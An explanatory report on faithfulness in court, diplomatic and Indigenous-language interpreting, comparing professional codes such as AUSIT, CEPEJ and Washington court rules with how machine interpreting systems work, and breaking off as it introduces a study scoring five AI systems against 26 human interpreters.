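# Faithfulness when AI models interpret in diplomacy, law and Indigenous languages

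## What do interpreters do, and how does a machine do it?

Interpreters convert speech from one language into another live. They work in front of listeners and have only a few seconds, whereas translators, in the strict sense, work with written text and can look words up and revise. Courts, asylum offices and international organisations need interpreters when a witness, applicant or delegate speaks a language that the other people in the room do not know. Some of these bodies have started to use AI systems for this work. This is usually called machine interpreting, whether the output is a voice or text on a screen.

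The speaker talks in the source language, and the listeners receive the target language. A rendition is what the interpreter or machine produces for a given stretch of speech. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it conveys what the speaker said, including tone, uncertainty and gaps, without adding anything. A qualified interpreter is a person whose language and interpreting skills have been tested or certified for the setting. Bilingual relatives and police officers usually lack this qualification.

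In consecutive interpreting, speaker and interpreter take turns. A turn can last from a single sentence to fifteen minutes or more, according to *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the interpreting literature by researchers at Apple. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, typically from a soundproof booth, and runs on average two to five seconds behind. A shorter lag means starting a sentence without enough context to finish it correctly, but a longer lag makes it harder to remember everything that was said. Interpreters under this pressure sometimes generalise, so that a spin dryer, a cooker and a vacuum cleaner become "electrical appliances". This matters little at a trade conference, but in a burglary trial the list of items may be the evidence.

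When no available interpreter knows both languages, interpreters work through a third language, which is called relay. A speaker of Mam, a Mayan language of Guatemala and southern Mexico, may need one interpreter from Mam into Spanish and another from Spanish into English. The second interpreter works only from the first one's Spanish, so if the first changes something, the second has no way of knowing and passes the change on to the courtroom in good English.

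Faithful interpreting can depart from the speaker's exact words. Sperber and colleagues describe conference interpreters as giving priority to the speaker's meaning, for example by explaining a cultural reference or correcting "million" to "billion" when the speaker has plainly misspoken. But their review mostly leaves out dialogue interpreting, the kind used in interviews and cross-examinations. A slip may matter in those settings, and professional rules for legal interpreting generally call for keeping even the hesitations.

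### One answer, five renditions

In an invented example, a lawyer asks a Spanish-speaking witness what a man did to her in a corridor. She answers, "Creo que me empujó. No, me, me tocó el brazo." A faithful English rendition is "I think he pushed me. No, he, he touched my arm." The repeated word changes from "me" to "he" because English puts the subject first. The "he" comes from the lawyer's question, since the Spanish verb does not show the subject's gender. The English keeps everything the witness conveyed: a guess, its withdrawal, a hesitation and a milder claim.

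| English rendition | What it does to the answer |
|---|---|
| "I think he pushed me. No, he, he touched my arm." | Keeps all of it |
| "He touched my arm." | Drops the self-correction |
| "He pushed me. No, he, he touched my arm." | Drops the hedge |
| "I think he pushed me. No, he, he grabbed my arm." | Changes the verb |
| "I think he pushed me. No, he, he only touched my arm." | Adds a word |

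How a judge would take each of these renditions is partly guesswork, but the general effect is fairly clear. The judge learns from the faithful rendition that the witness used a strong word, doubted it and took it back. Opposing counsel will call that wavering, and someone else may think it shows a careful witness, but both are arguing about something she said.

"He touched my arm" contains an omission, meaning source content that is missing from the rendition. It makes the witness sound calm and certain, but this could harm her. If she told the police that same night that the man had pushed her, the record would hold two flat statements that contradict each other, without the self-correction that might have explained the difference. A rendition tidied in the same way could instead keep only "I think he pushed me", an accusation that she withdrew a second later.

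Without "I think", the witness seems to accuse a man outright and then immediately retract it, although in Spanish she never claimed to be sure. A judge relying on the English could reasonably find her unreliable, or worse. Dropping a hedge is both an omission and a form of smoothing, which means making speech tidier, milder or more certain than it was. Removing hesitations and softening insults are also forms of smoothing.

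The verb "grabbed" is a distortion, which is content that appears in the rendition but with a different meaning from the source. The witness now seems to describe a different use of force, which makes the man's position a good deal worse. If counsel later asks her why she said "grabbed" and she denies saying it, she will seem to be changing her story. This rendition also preserves every hesitation, so it sounds as authentic as the faithful one. The word "only" in the last rendition is an addition, which is content with no counterpart in the source. It makes the witness seem to play down the incident.

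All four altered renditions are silent meaning shifts. They are fluent, answer the question and give listeners no sign that anything has changed. Garbled English would prompt somebody to ask for a repeat. Any of the four could also be a critical error, which is a translation error that could change a decision, a right or a relationship. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) uses a similar notion for written text, covering mistranslations that reverse the intent, distort the facts or introduce a social bias.

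### From sound to text to sound

Most commercial machine interpreting systems have been cascades, according to *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026), which compares five such products with human interpreters working from English into Chinese. In a cascade, software first picks out the stretches of audio that contain speech, and a speech recogniser turns them into text in the source language. A translation model then converts that text into the target language. Finally, a synthetic voice may read the result aloud, although most of the systems Ding examined only display it as text on a screen.

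Each step works only from the previous step's output, much as the second interpreter in a relay works only from the first one's words. A word that the recogniser gets wrong can therefore carry through into the translation. The witness's "Me tocó el brazo" means "he touched my arm". "Me tomó el brazo", which differs by one consonant, means that he took hold of it, and can fairly be translated as "he grabbed my arm". If the recogniser outputs "tomó", the translation model receives a valid Spanish sentence and translates it correctly. The later steps can't detect the error because they don't receive the audio. Anything else missing from the transcript is also lost, such as a pause, a repeated "me" or a shaking voice.

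Live speech also makes timing difficult. A system that waited for the end of every sentence would fall behind, so it starts early and sometimes has to revise. DeepL, a German translation company, uses the word "flickering" for subtitles that change as a model corrects them. Ding scored only the final text, but a courtroom would also see the interim versions. For a second or so, the screen might show only "I think he pushed me". The system could later correct those words on the screen, but it could not erase them if a synthetic voice had already spoken them.

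### Speech straight to speech

An end-to-end speech model turns source-language audio into target-language speech without a separate transcription stage. DeepL's earlier voice products transcribed first. Its Aure v2, launched on 26 November 2026, combines transcription, translation and speech generation in one process, according to EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026). This is faster, and it lets the model use the speaker's voice as well as the words. DeepL designed the first Aure, released two weeks earlier, to carry over tone, emotion, emphasis and pace.

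In its June 2026 launch announcement, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, Google makes a similar promise for its own speech-to-speech model. It says the output keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, and is also "smooth, natural-sounding". These aims are compatible for most speakers, but they may conflict when a witness stumbles, because a rendition that keeps her stumble is not smooth.

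Product descriptions are a poor guide to which design a system uses. In April 2026, the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore applied "end-to-end" to a DeepL product that it described as speech recognition followed by translation and then synthesis, which is a cascade. As Ding points out, a source-language transcript on the screen doesn't prove that a system is a cascade, because an end-to-end model can also output one.

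The difference affects how someone can check a rendition afterwards. In a cascade, the system translates the transcript, so a bilingual reader can use it to locate the step that failed. Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, the developer documentation for the June model, says that transcripts are available for both the incoming and the outgoing speech. It also warns that heavy accents or closely related languages can confuse language detection, but says this should affect only the source transcript and leave the translation accurate. If so, the model does not translate from the transcript. The transcript could then be wrong where the translation is right, and presumably the other way round, so only the original audio would settle a dispute.

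General-purpose language models can do the same job. One can translate the transcript in the middle of a cascade, using a written prompt that explains who is speaking to whom and what the hearing is about. A model can also handle speech directly. OpenAI built GPT-Live, the voice model in ChatGPT, to process incoming speech while it produces its own. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes a model that selects many times a second between speaking, pausing, interrupting and continuing to take in speech, and names live translation as one use. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate only translates what comes in and accepts no instructions, so a court could not tell it to keep hesitations or give it the names in the case. A general-purpose model accepts such instructions, but it is designed as an assistant and may help a speaker along in ways that an interpreter must not.

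### What is in use in late 2026

Machine interpreting no longer requires special equipment, and an official who is short of an interpreter probably already carries a device that can do it. Google released Gemini 4 Live Translate on 2 December 2026. It covers more than 70 languages and begins speaking in under two seconds, down from over three in the previous version, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*. It is available in the Google Translate app, in smart glasses and, with some subscriptions, in Google Meet video calls, where Google (2026) had extended speech translation to 63 languages in October. Zoom launched spoken translation in July with English, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish, according to Cabral (2026) in *Zoom launches live voice translation, with Arabic coming in late 2026*. Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting, which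 also offer spoken translation, were among the products Ding tested in February. GPT-Live reached all ChatGPT users, including free users, on 8 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak at the same time*. Chopra and colleagues mention Apple's AirPods Pro 3 earbuds and Ray-Ban Meta glasses as everyday devices with built-in translation.

A translation model's headline language count may include languages it cannot produce. GPT-Realtime-Translate, a model for software developers described in OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), accepts speech in more than 70 languages but produces it in 13. An asylum interview needs interpretation in both directions, because the applicant must understand the questions as well as answer them.

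The quality figures that companies publish also don't show whether a machine would interpret a witness faithfully. DeepL reports 32% fewer errors for Aure v2 than for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate between English and Japanese, but EconoTimes notes that the company did not define an error, so a missing "I think" may or may not count as one. According to the *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, Google measured translation quality, delay and the naturalness of the speech. It scored quality with an automatic measure based on counting errors, and the average score can be excellent even when the sentence that decides a case is wrong.

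A low-resource language is one with little digital text or recorded speech from which a model can learn. The amount of data doesn't necessarily depend on the number of speakers. Google's documentation for the June model lists Icelandic, which has a few hundred thousand speakers, as a supported language, but not Quechua, which has several million in the Andes. The list includes no Indigenous language of the Americas, Australia or New Zealand.

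### Who is in a position to notice

A human interpreter takes part in the conversation. Sperber and colleagues describe interpreters who ask the speaker to clarify, refuse to work when the sound is too poor, or tell the audience that the speaker "may have said" a certain word. The speech translation systems they reviewed in 2025 did very little of this. GPT-Live can at least interrupt, but an interruption helps only if some part of the process flags something as uncertain, and in the "tomó" example every step after recognition worked as it should.

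Machine interpreting differs from most other uses of AI in an office or a court because the people in the room usually cannot check the output. A lawyer who receives an AI-drafted brief can look up the cases it cites, but a judge who receives a rendition usually does not understand the source language and so cannot compare the two. The witness knows what she said but cannot follow what the court was told. Only someone who knows both languages can check the rendition against the source, and a court is most likely to turn to a machine when no such person is available.

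The problem is therefore one of oversight as much as accuracy. Chopra and colleagues insist that translation workflows keep human oversight, and they warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output because a machine produced it. Fluent output can only strengthen that tendency. In an American courtroom, a clerk, juror or lawyer might catch an error involving the Spanish word "tocó" and object, but there is almost no chance that any of them would catch a similar error in Mam.

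## What do professional rules require an interpreter to preserve?

An interpreter in a courtroom usually has to follow both a professional association's code and the rules that the court or the country's constitution adds. The codes are very similar, and the British Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) lists eight principles that recur in them, including accuracy, impartiality and clear limits to the interpreter's role. But Viezzi, in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, compares more than 20 such documents and calls the accuracy rules "inherently fuzzy". Much of the fuzziness is about whether the interpreter must convey only the speaker's point or also the way the speaker made it. A court wants both, while a conference audience mostly wants the point. A patient or defendant from a small language community may also need an explanation that the speaker never gave.

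### Accuracy without word-for-word copying

The *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) defines an accurate rendition as one that is "optimal and complete" and preserves the content and intent of the source without distortion or omission. New Zealand's association has also adopted the code, and many Australian agencies require even non-members of AUSIT to follow it. The word "optimal" leaves room for judgement, which interpreters need because no two languages match word for word.

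Judges nevertheless like to ask for "verbatim" interpreting. *On Verbatim* (Estrada, 2026), a post by an American court interpreter on the blog of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT), shows what can happen when an interpreter obliges. At a capital murder trial, a prosecution witness said of the victim, "estaba agonizando", which means only that she was dying. The interpreter chose the English verb that looks most like the Spanish one and said "she was agonizing". This suggested a torturous death, which might have counted as an aggravating element in the killing. The interpreter conferred with a second interpreter who was present, and the record now has "she was dying". Without that colleague, the error could easily have stayed in the record.

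Interpreters need to take the same care with questions as with answers. A judge who asks whether a defendant has "had an opportunity" to review a report wants to know whether he has read it. Estrada warns against "¿ha tenido tiempo de ver...?", which asks whether he has had time. The phrase is ordinary Spanish, but defendants who hear it start to complain about feeling rushed.

Washington Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) support the point about word choice with a 1974 experiment by Loftus and Palmer, who showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the question used the verb "smashed" and 31.8 when it used "contacted". The experiment did not involve interpreters, but an interpreter chooses a verb for every question in a cross-examination, and that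 choice could in principle change the witness's answer.

### Leaving nothing out and adding nothing

American court codes spell out completeness in more detail than AUSIT does. TAJIT's *Code of Ethics*, which binds members of the Texas association of court interpreters, forbids distorting a message through addition, omission, explanation or paraphrase. Its eight canons cover the same subjects, in the same order, as the NAJIT code summarised in *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III* (Korp Edwards, 2012). On Korp Edwards's reading, a rendition is accurate if it matches every unit of meaning in the source. Virginia Courts (2002) also require interpreters to work "without explanation".

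These rules cover even very small changes. Washington Courts tell interpreters not to turn "No" into "No, Your Honor", or "Uh-huh" into "Yes". If a witness says the police came "at seven", the interpreter may not say "at seven a.m.", even if earlier testimony established that it was morning. The interpreter may not render a single word for eyeglasses as "eyeglasses or spectacles", because jurors could think the witness wavered between two terms. If a lawyer says "watch and observe", the interpreter must keep both verbs despite the apparent redundancy, because they may differ in law. If an attorney asks for a summary of a long document, the interpreter must decline, but may interpret the attorney's own summary.

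In *R v Tran* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial after an interpreter gave a Vietnamese-speaking defendant only a condensed version of some testimony. The interpreter was also a defence witness at the sexual assault trial, and the testimony he condensed was his own, given in English. The court held that section 14 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which guarantees an interpreter to a party or witness who does not understand the language of the proceedings, also sets a standard for the quality of the interpretation. The Action Committee's *Interpretation in the Courts*, guidance for Canadian courts, still lists the five qualities from that case law: interpretation must be continuous, precise, impartial, competent and contemporaneous.

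The court in *Tran* required the defendant to show that the interpretation fell short, though it did not demand perfection. He did not have to prove that the missing material would have changed the verdict, which would be hard to do for words he never heard. The gap was easy to show because the testimony was in English and the summary was plainly shorter. A dropped "I think" in a defendant's own language would be much harder to establish, and the right does not help a defendant if nobody notices the failure.

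### Keeping the stumbles

CEPEJ's *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* explain most fully why an interpreter should preserve bad speech. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, adopted them in June 2026 as practical advice to courts, judges and prosecutors. It observes that listeners tend to take fluent, well-phrased interpreting for good interpreting, while real speakers hesitate, contradict themselves and point at things instead of naming them. An interpreter who reproduces all this may sound incompetent. CEPEJ therefore puts part of the duty on the institution, which should let interpreters preserve pauses, hesitations and false starts without pressure to "smooth out" the content. In its first guideline, on qualifications, CEPEJ treats legal interpreting as requiring much more than knowing two languages, including the ability to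 render incomplete or hesitant statements accurately.

The sixteenth guideline applies this to vulnerable speakers, such as children, trafficking victims and traumatised people. Their accounts may come out in fragments or in the wrong order, and CEPEJ warns that a pause or an apparent inconsistency may reflect stress rather than evasion. Interpreters must keep these features, even though tidying them might spare a frightened witness some hostile questions. The interpreter cannot know which inconsistency will matter later, and a judge who has heard only a tidied version cannot take the distress into account.

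Under the Washington manual, an interpreter keeps every repetition in "I, I, I didn't see it", along with fillers such as "well" and "to be honest". An interpreter who stumbles says "interpreter correction" before going on, so that nobody attributes the false start to the witness. The interpreter also has to match the speaker's formality, so "What did you observe the subject do subsequently?" should not become "What did you see him do next?" if the target language has equally formal words. An obscenity calls for an equally offensive equivalent, which is seldom the literal translation. The interpreter's voice should convey the speaker's anger or timidity, but without acting.

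There are exceptions, which require judgement. An interpreter does not imitate a stutter, because everyone can hear it. Some languages repeat a word to show emphasis or continuous action, so an interpreter may properly render "she was talking and talking" as "she kept on talking". Interpreters and anyone checking their work therefore have to know whether a repetition is a hesitation or part of the grammar.

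AUSIT requires interpreters to maintain speakers' emotions in every setting, without softening or strengthening what they say. It requires them to keep incoherence, hesitations and unclear statements only in specific contexts, such as courts and psychometric assessments. Tidying up a muddled sentence may therefore be part of an interpreter's job at a parents' evening, but it would breach the code in court.

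### How manner affects a witness's credibility

All of this assumes that listeners judge witnesses partly by their manner. Susan Berk-Seligson, an American linguist, tested the assumption for *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), after recording more than a hundred hours of proceedings in American courts. She played 551 mock jurors recordings of a Spanish-speaking witness with an English rendition. The facts were the same in both versions, but the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms, such as "sir", in one and left them out in the other. The witness came across as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy in the polite version, so an interpreter who leaves out "sir" as padding can lower a witness's standing even when the facts are unchanged.

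Research on hedges and hesitations began with witnesses who did not need an interpreter. In the 1970s, William O'Barr and colleagues at Duke University compared two styles of testimony with the same content. One was direct, and the other, which they called powerless, was full of hedges, hesitations, intensifiers and polite forms. Listeners found the powerless witnesses less credible. Berk-Seligson then tested hedged and unhedged renditions of interpreted testimony and also found that the interpreter's wording affected the ratings. Polite forms were part of the style that hurt O'Barr's witnesses, but they helped Berk-Seligson's. O'Barr's team varied the features together, so their result can't show the effect of politeness alone.

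Sandra Hale studied Spanish-speaking witnesses in Australian hearings for *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004). She found that interpreters paid more attention to the content of answers than to their style. Some tidied up halting answers, and others added hesitations to confident ones. When Hale asked people to rate witnesses from different versions of their answers, the style affected how credible, competent and intelligent the witnesses seemed. Tidying up an answer can therefore help a witness, but it is still a breach because the court then assesses the interpreter's manner of speaking instead of the witness's.

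These experiments measured impressions of short recordings. A real jury sees the witness's face, hears the original voice under the interpreter's, weighs other evidence and deliberates, so the ratings can't show whether verdicts would change. But they are evidence that politeness and hesitation affect how listeners judge a witness. In cases that depend on whether one person is believed, such as many asylum claims, that impression may be most of what the decision-maker has.

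### Taking no side

AUSIT's members may not voice an opinion on any matter or person during an assignment, even if asked. If a speaker tells an obvious lie, the interpreter must convey it in the same manner. Interpreters must also keep everyone informed of side comments, so that no party can communicate privately. EULITA's *Code of Ethics*, from the European association for legal interpreters and translators, covers hearings as well as police interviews and consultations with defence lawyers, where the interpreter may spend hours alone with one side. CEPEJ names impartiality, independence, confidentiality and clear role boundaries as the core of the EULITA code, and notes that many national codes reflect it.

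CEPEJ's sixth guideline asks the judge to announce the interpreter's role at the start of the hearing. The interpreter does not advise anyone, explain legal consequences, mediate or advocate. The judge should say that the interpreter will interpret everything, and tell participants to address the court rather than the interpreter. CEPEJ also warns that in small language communities, the interpreter may know the witness's family or people may expect loyalty from him. Judges should consider perceived risks to independence as well as actual ones, because a witness who fears gossip at home may say less than she knows.

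The clearest argument for neutrality comes from outside the courts, in *Professional ethics in interpreter training* (Jones, 2024), which draws on a career in the institutions of the European Union. An interpreter who finds a speaker repellent will be tempted to tone the speech down, but Jones argues that this protects the speaker, because other delegates can refute a defence of atrocities only if they have heard it in full. He once interpreted for both an Israeli minister and a Palestinian representative in the same peace negotiations. He could not have agreed with both, and he thinks his accuracy served the talks better than his opinions would have.

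### Asking, correcting and admitting limits

An interpreter who does not understand something must ask, and TAJIT forbids guessing. AUSIT also requires the interpreter to tell all participants what is happening, because otherwise one side watches a conversation it can't follow.

An interpreter may understand every word and still need more information to translate a sentence. The Spanish "sus ojos" can mean your, his, her or their eyes, and the interpreter has to choose one in English. A Russian interpreter can't translate "nurse" without knowing whether the nurse is a man or a woman. Washington Courts want the interpreter to ask for clarification in such cases, briefly and without explaining the grammar at length. But where the target language allows the same ambiguity, the interpreter should keep it. "Where did the car hit you?" may refer to a street or a part of the body, and the lawyer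 may have left it ambiguous on purpose.

Under CEPEJ's tenth guideline, judges and lawyers should deal with ambiguity openly on the record and should not expect the interpreter to "repair" an unclear statement. The person who made the statement has to clarify it. This takes time, and a judge in a busy court may resent it, but a later reader of the transcript can then see that the witness was unclear and how she resolved it. If the interpreter silently picks one meaning, that reader sees a clear answer and cannot tell that the original was ambiguous.

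The duty to correct one's own mistakes is just as explicit. Under the Washington rules, an interpreter who learns from later testimony that the "clock" in an earlier answer was a wristwatch must tell the judge at the first opportunity. Interpreters who work in pairs must also respond to a colleague's substantive error by asking to confer and letting the colleague correct it on the record. The Action Committee wants interpreters to feel comfortable interrupting for this purpose. But interpreters can correct only the errors they notice. The Washington manual cites a small pilot study by Moser-Mercer and colleagues (1998) in which tired conference interpreters began to make errors of meaning well before they were aware of it.

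Interpreters must also disclose poor working conditions and limits to their competence. TAJIT's members must tell the court about fatigue, poor sound, unfamiliar terminology or too little time to prepare, and must decline work under conditions that make compliance impossible. An AUSIT interpreter who finds mid-assignment that the job is beyond her must tell the client immediately. Under the Washington manual, an interpreter who has trouble communicating with someone in Spanish should say so, because Spanish may be that person's second language. This duty matters especially for Indigenous speakers, because the right interpreter may appear from the record to be present, and the interpreter's own unease may be the only sign of a problem. The *Code of Ethics* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida treats sworn interpreters as officers of the court during an assignment,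 which helps explain why courts expect such candour.

### Conference interpreters may leave things out

The International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) represents people who interpret at international meetings. Its *Code of professional ethics* (2014), in its 2018 version, has no clause on accuracy or completeness. The closest provision is an undertaking to work "with all due professionalism". The code binds members to "the strictest secrecy" and bars them from assignments for which they are not qualified. Under the code, they should also insist on good sound, a direct view of the speaker and documents in advance, and try to avoid teams that rely systematically on relay.

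Training and custom cover what the rules leave out, and they give interpreters a good deal of freedom. According to Sperber and colleagues, a consecutive interpreter at a conference should aim for about 75% of the original speaking time. A simultaneous interpreter may leave out non-crucial content to avoid speaking too fast to follow. Researchers call this strategic omission, meaning that the interpreter drops a detail on purpose to protect the rest of the message. A simultaneous interpreter may also open a speech with "ladies and gentlemen" when the speaker didn't, so that listeners know the channel is working.

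The two traditions disagree most directly about a speaker's mistakes. Conference interpreters worry that if they pass on an obvious slip, the audience will blame them and stop trusting them, and Sperber and colleagues give this as a reason to correct the slip or signal doubt. Washington Courts anticipate this worry but require the interpreter to repeat the wrong name or date, even if it looks like her own error. Jones takes a middle position, letting interpreters correct a minor slip if they are fairly sure it is one. Otherwise they can add "the speaker says" to alert listeners, or repeat the mistake as it stands, since the other delegates may need to know that the speaker is misinformed.

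Conference interpreters have some freedom to edit what a speaker says, but not to soften it. Jones lets them silently correct a slip of the tongue but not tone down an extreme statement even slightly. In diplomacy, the ban on softening matters more than the permission to correct slips, because a delegation that hears a threat as a mild complaint will respond to the wrong message. Sperber and colleagues want builders of translation systems to learn from conference interpreters, which seems sensible for lectures and business meetings. But a system that learned to be brief, clear and pleasant to listen to would need different instructions before it interpreted for a witness.

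### Who explains the culture?

Kinship terms, foods, forms of address and legal concepts often have no equivalent in the other language. In a Washington court, the interpreter may leave such a word in the source language, spell it for the record and, if there is confusion, tell the judge that it has no direct equivalent. She does not explain the word herself, but the lawyers can ask the witness what it means. The manual repeatedly warns interpreters against becoming expert witnesses. There is some reason for this, since nobody cross-examines an interpreter about an explanation she adds to an answer.

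That arrangement depends on the witness being able to explain and the lawyers realising they should ask. It works less well when the court's own concepts are the foreign ones. The Action Committee notes that many Indigenous languages lack words for a one-for-one translation of Canadian legal concepts. It says this may require courts to depart from the direct interpretation they prefer, but not how far. An interpreter who needs several sentences to convey "bail" is deciding which features of bail matter, and a defendant may act on that description. Simultaneous interpreting can also be a problem, however accurate it is, because some Indigenous cultures regard talking over another person as disrespectful.

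The rules for community interpreters, who work in places like clinics, schools and welfare offices, allow more of this. Garcia Beyaert and colleagues (2015) give intercultural communication its own heading in their standards, next to accuracy, impartiality and transparency. ISO's *Interpreting services* (2019), the international standard for legal interpreting known as ISO 20228, also lists intercultural and interpersonal competences alongside linguistic ones among those that legal interpreters need. So hardly anyone disputes that interpreters should understand the culture, but people disagree about whether they may voice that understanding, and in whose name.

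Under CEPEJ's approach to sign languages, when a concept such as probation has no established sign, the judge briefly explains it on the record and the interpreter renders the explanation. The judge remains responsible for the law, and everyone hears the explanation the defendant is given. The same procedure should work for many spoken Indigenous languages, as long as the interpreter feels free to say that the language has no word for a concept.

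### Can an interpreter be neutral at all?

Cecilia Wadensjö's *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998) challenged the old ideal of the interpreter as a conduit who carries words from one language into another and contributes nothing. Using recordings of encounters between Swedish officials or medical staff and Russian speakers, she compared what people said with what the interpreters produced. The interpreters often expanded, shortened or summarised. Some of what they said had no source in either party's words, such as a request to wait or a prompt to continue. Wadensjö did not regard all of this as bad practice, because when two people cannot follow each other, somebody has to manage whose turn it is, and only the interpreter can. On her account, interpreters coordinate a conversation as well as relay it, and the rules had largely ignored the coordination.

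Claudia Angelelli took the argument further in *Medical Interpreting and Cross-cultural Communication* (2004). Over a long period of observation at a Californian hospital, she saw interpreters explain terms, adjust the tone and sometimes side with a patient or a doctor. She also surveyed conference, court and medical interpreters in North America and found that they saw themselves as participants to varying degrees. Angelelli argued that a code that assumes an invisible interpreter hides the power interpreters hold and leaves them untrained to use it. The argument also reached code-writers. *Rewriting the AUSIT Code of Ethics* reports that the practitioner's role and autonomy were among the matters debated extensively when AUSIT revised its code.

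Defenders of strict limits can accept most of these observations. Jones concedes that neutrality is sometimes very hard and asks interpreters to strive for it. He is alarmed by the idea that because interpreters have influence, they may choose how to use it. He discusses a translator, a married gay man, who recorded the French voice-over for a religious organisation's video against gay marriage and considered leaving its language errors in as quiet sabotage. Other scholars recommend the case for classroom debate. Jones thinks that even debating deliberate inaccuracy is dangerous, and that an interpreter with strong objections should turn the job down beforehand. CEPEJ defends role limits on more practical grounds, arguing that blurred roles lead to side conversations, unintended bias and people in the same room knowing different things.

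The two camps probably disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hardly any modern code describes the interpreter as a pure conduit. AUSIT and CEPEJ both expect interpreters to interrupt, ask and clarify, which covers much of the coordinating that Wadensjö recorded, as long as interpreters do it openly. Her evidence is strong against the view that interpreters merely relay words, but it can't settle what they ought to do with testimony, because a common practice may still be unfair to the other side. Angelelli's hospital findings apply only partly to courts. A doctor and a patient usually want the same outcome and may both welcome a softer phrase, whereas opposing counsel has not agreed to one.

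It is hardest to decide whether an interpreter should offer an explanation nobody requested, because silence may also mislead. Korp Edwards would judge the explanation by whether it gives the person, as nearly as possible, the experience of someone who faced no language barrier. The test is attractive, but it relies on the interpreter's estimate of what the listener would otherwise have understood. The strict rule against such explanations makes some conversations worse, but it leaves interpreters fewer decisions that nobody can review. It seems the better choice for testimony but may well not be for a clinic.

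### Which breaches could a listener notice?

The table assumes a listener who knows only the target language.

| Norm | What a breach looks like | Could the listener notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "She was dying" becomes "she was agonizing" | No, if the sentence fits the case |
| Completeness | A long answer comes out as one sentence | Often, from the length; a missing "I think" leaves no trace |
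| No additions | "No" becomes "No, Your Honor" | Rarely |
| Hesitations kept | "I, I, I didn't see it" becomes "I didn't see it" | Perhaps, because stumbling is audible in any language |
| Register and tone | An insult comes out as a mild complaint | Perhaps from the speaker's voice, but not from the words |
| Impartiality | The interpreter advises a witness or favours one side's wording | A side conversation, yes; slanted wording, hardly ever |
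| Asking when unclear | The interpreter guesses whose eyes "sus ojos" are | No, because the guess sounds like a clear answer |
| Correcting errors | The interpreter realises that "clock" meant "watch" and keeps quiet | Only if later evidence conflicts with it |
| Admitting limits | The interpreter carries on in Spanish with a witness who mainly speaks Mam | Perhaps, if answers stop fitting the questions |
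| Explaining only openly | The interpreter's gloss on a custom passes as the witness's own words | No, unless the interpreter announces it |

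## How do the errors of human and machine interpreters differ?

Human interpreters sometimes fall far short of their codes, and any comparison with machines has to take that into account. In the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, an Arabic-speaking woman testified through a court-appointed interpreter against her former husband, who faced 12 charges over the alleged exploitation of her and their six children. According to Robbie (2026), in *Supreme Court trial continues despite interpreter making over 200 errors*, the accused then hired a second, accredited interpreter, who checked the transcripts and found more than 200 omissions, additions and mistranslations. In one passage, the original English said that the man hit one of the children with a metal bar, while the corrected version said that he hit the television.

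The defence called about 100 of the errors prejudicial. It argued that together they made the witness seem isolated and completely unaware of what was happening, when in Arabic she had shown some understanding of it. Justice John Champion refused to strike out her evidence and ordered an amended transcript instead. The transcript replaces the mistranslations with agreed wording and restores the missing material, and the jury must disregard any words the interpreter added.

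The figure of 200 errors comes from an interpreter hired by one side, and it can't be converted to an error rate without the length of the testimony. Still, the case shows that human interpreters, like machines, can invent content as well as omit it. The original interpreter's fluent English rendering mentioned a child where the speaker had mentioned a television. The errors were found because the defendant paid someone to recheck the transcripts.

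The trial involved no AI. UNSW Sydney's *Lost in translation?* (2026) discusses the case. In it, Sandra Hale says that poor working conditions can affect the quality of even very experienced interpreters' work.

### Why interpreters work in pairs

Fatigue is one reason human interpreters make errors. NAJIT, the American court interpreters' association, wants a team of at least two for any legal proceeding that may involve more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting, or more than 60 minutes of consecutive interpreting. The interpreters swap roles about every 15 to 20 minutes. Whoever is not speaking keeps listening, supplies terms and signals when a correction may be needed. A second interpreter did much the same at the murder trial where "dying" had been translated as "agonizing".

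The evidence for the exact thresholds is fairly thin. NAJIT cites professional guidelines, a 1997 article on fatigue and the small pilot study by Moser-Mercer and colleagues mentioned above. It also represents the interpreters who would get the extra work. But if tired interpreters miss their own errors, as the pilot study suggests, they can't be relied on to ask for a break in time, and a second listener is a good idea whatever the right threshold is. American courts have been slow to accept this for spoken languages, although sign language interpreters have worked in pairs for decades.

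A machine interpreter does not get tired, and one good system can serve many hearings at once. But machines and people make different kinds of errors, so a court cannot compare them by error counts alone.

### Five systems and 26 people

Ding made the most detailed comparison so far, between five products and 26 people, with material recorded in February 2026. The products, which Ding reports in random order as Systems A to E, were Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. The people were 14 professionals with about ten years' experience on average and 12 advanced students. All were native Chinese speakers and interpreted simultaneously from English. They learned the topic only on arrival and had a live English transcript for half of the renditions.

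All the interpreters worked on the same two recordings. One was a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and the other was an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Ding took two consecutive extracts from each recording, Texts 1 and 2 from the speech and Texts 3 and 4 from the interview.

Two experienced conference interpreters, one of them Ding, divided each text into about 25 segments with one key message each. They recorded a major error where a rendition distorted, contradicted or omitted the key message, or added a substantial claim. A minor error made the rendition less precise but left the message intact. The score combines them:

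score = major errors + (minor errors ÷ 5)

On Text 2, System B made five major errors (four of meaning and one omission) and 10 minor errors, nine of them small shifts in meaning. Dividing the minor errors by five and adding the major errors gives a score of 10/5 + 5 = 7.0, where lower is better.

The table gives each score, with the number of the 26 people whom the system beat in brackets.

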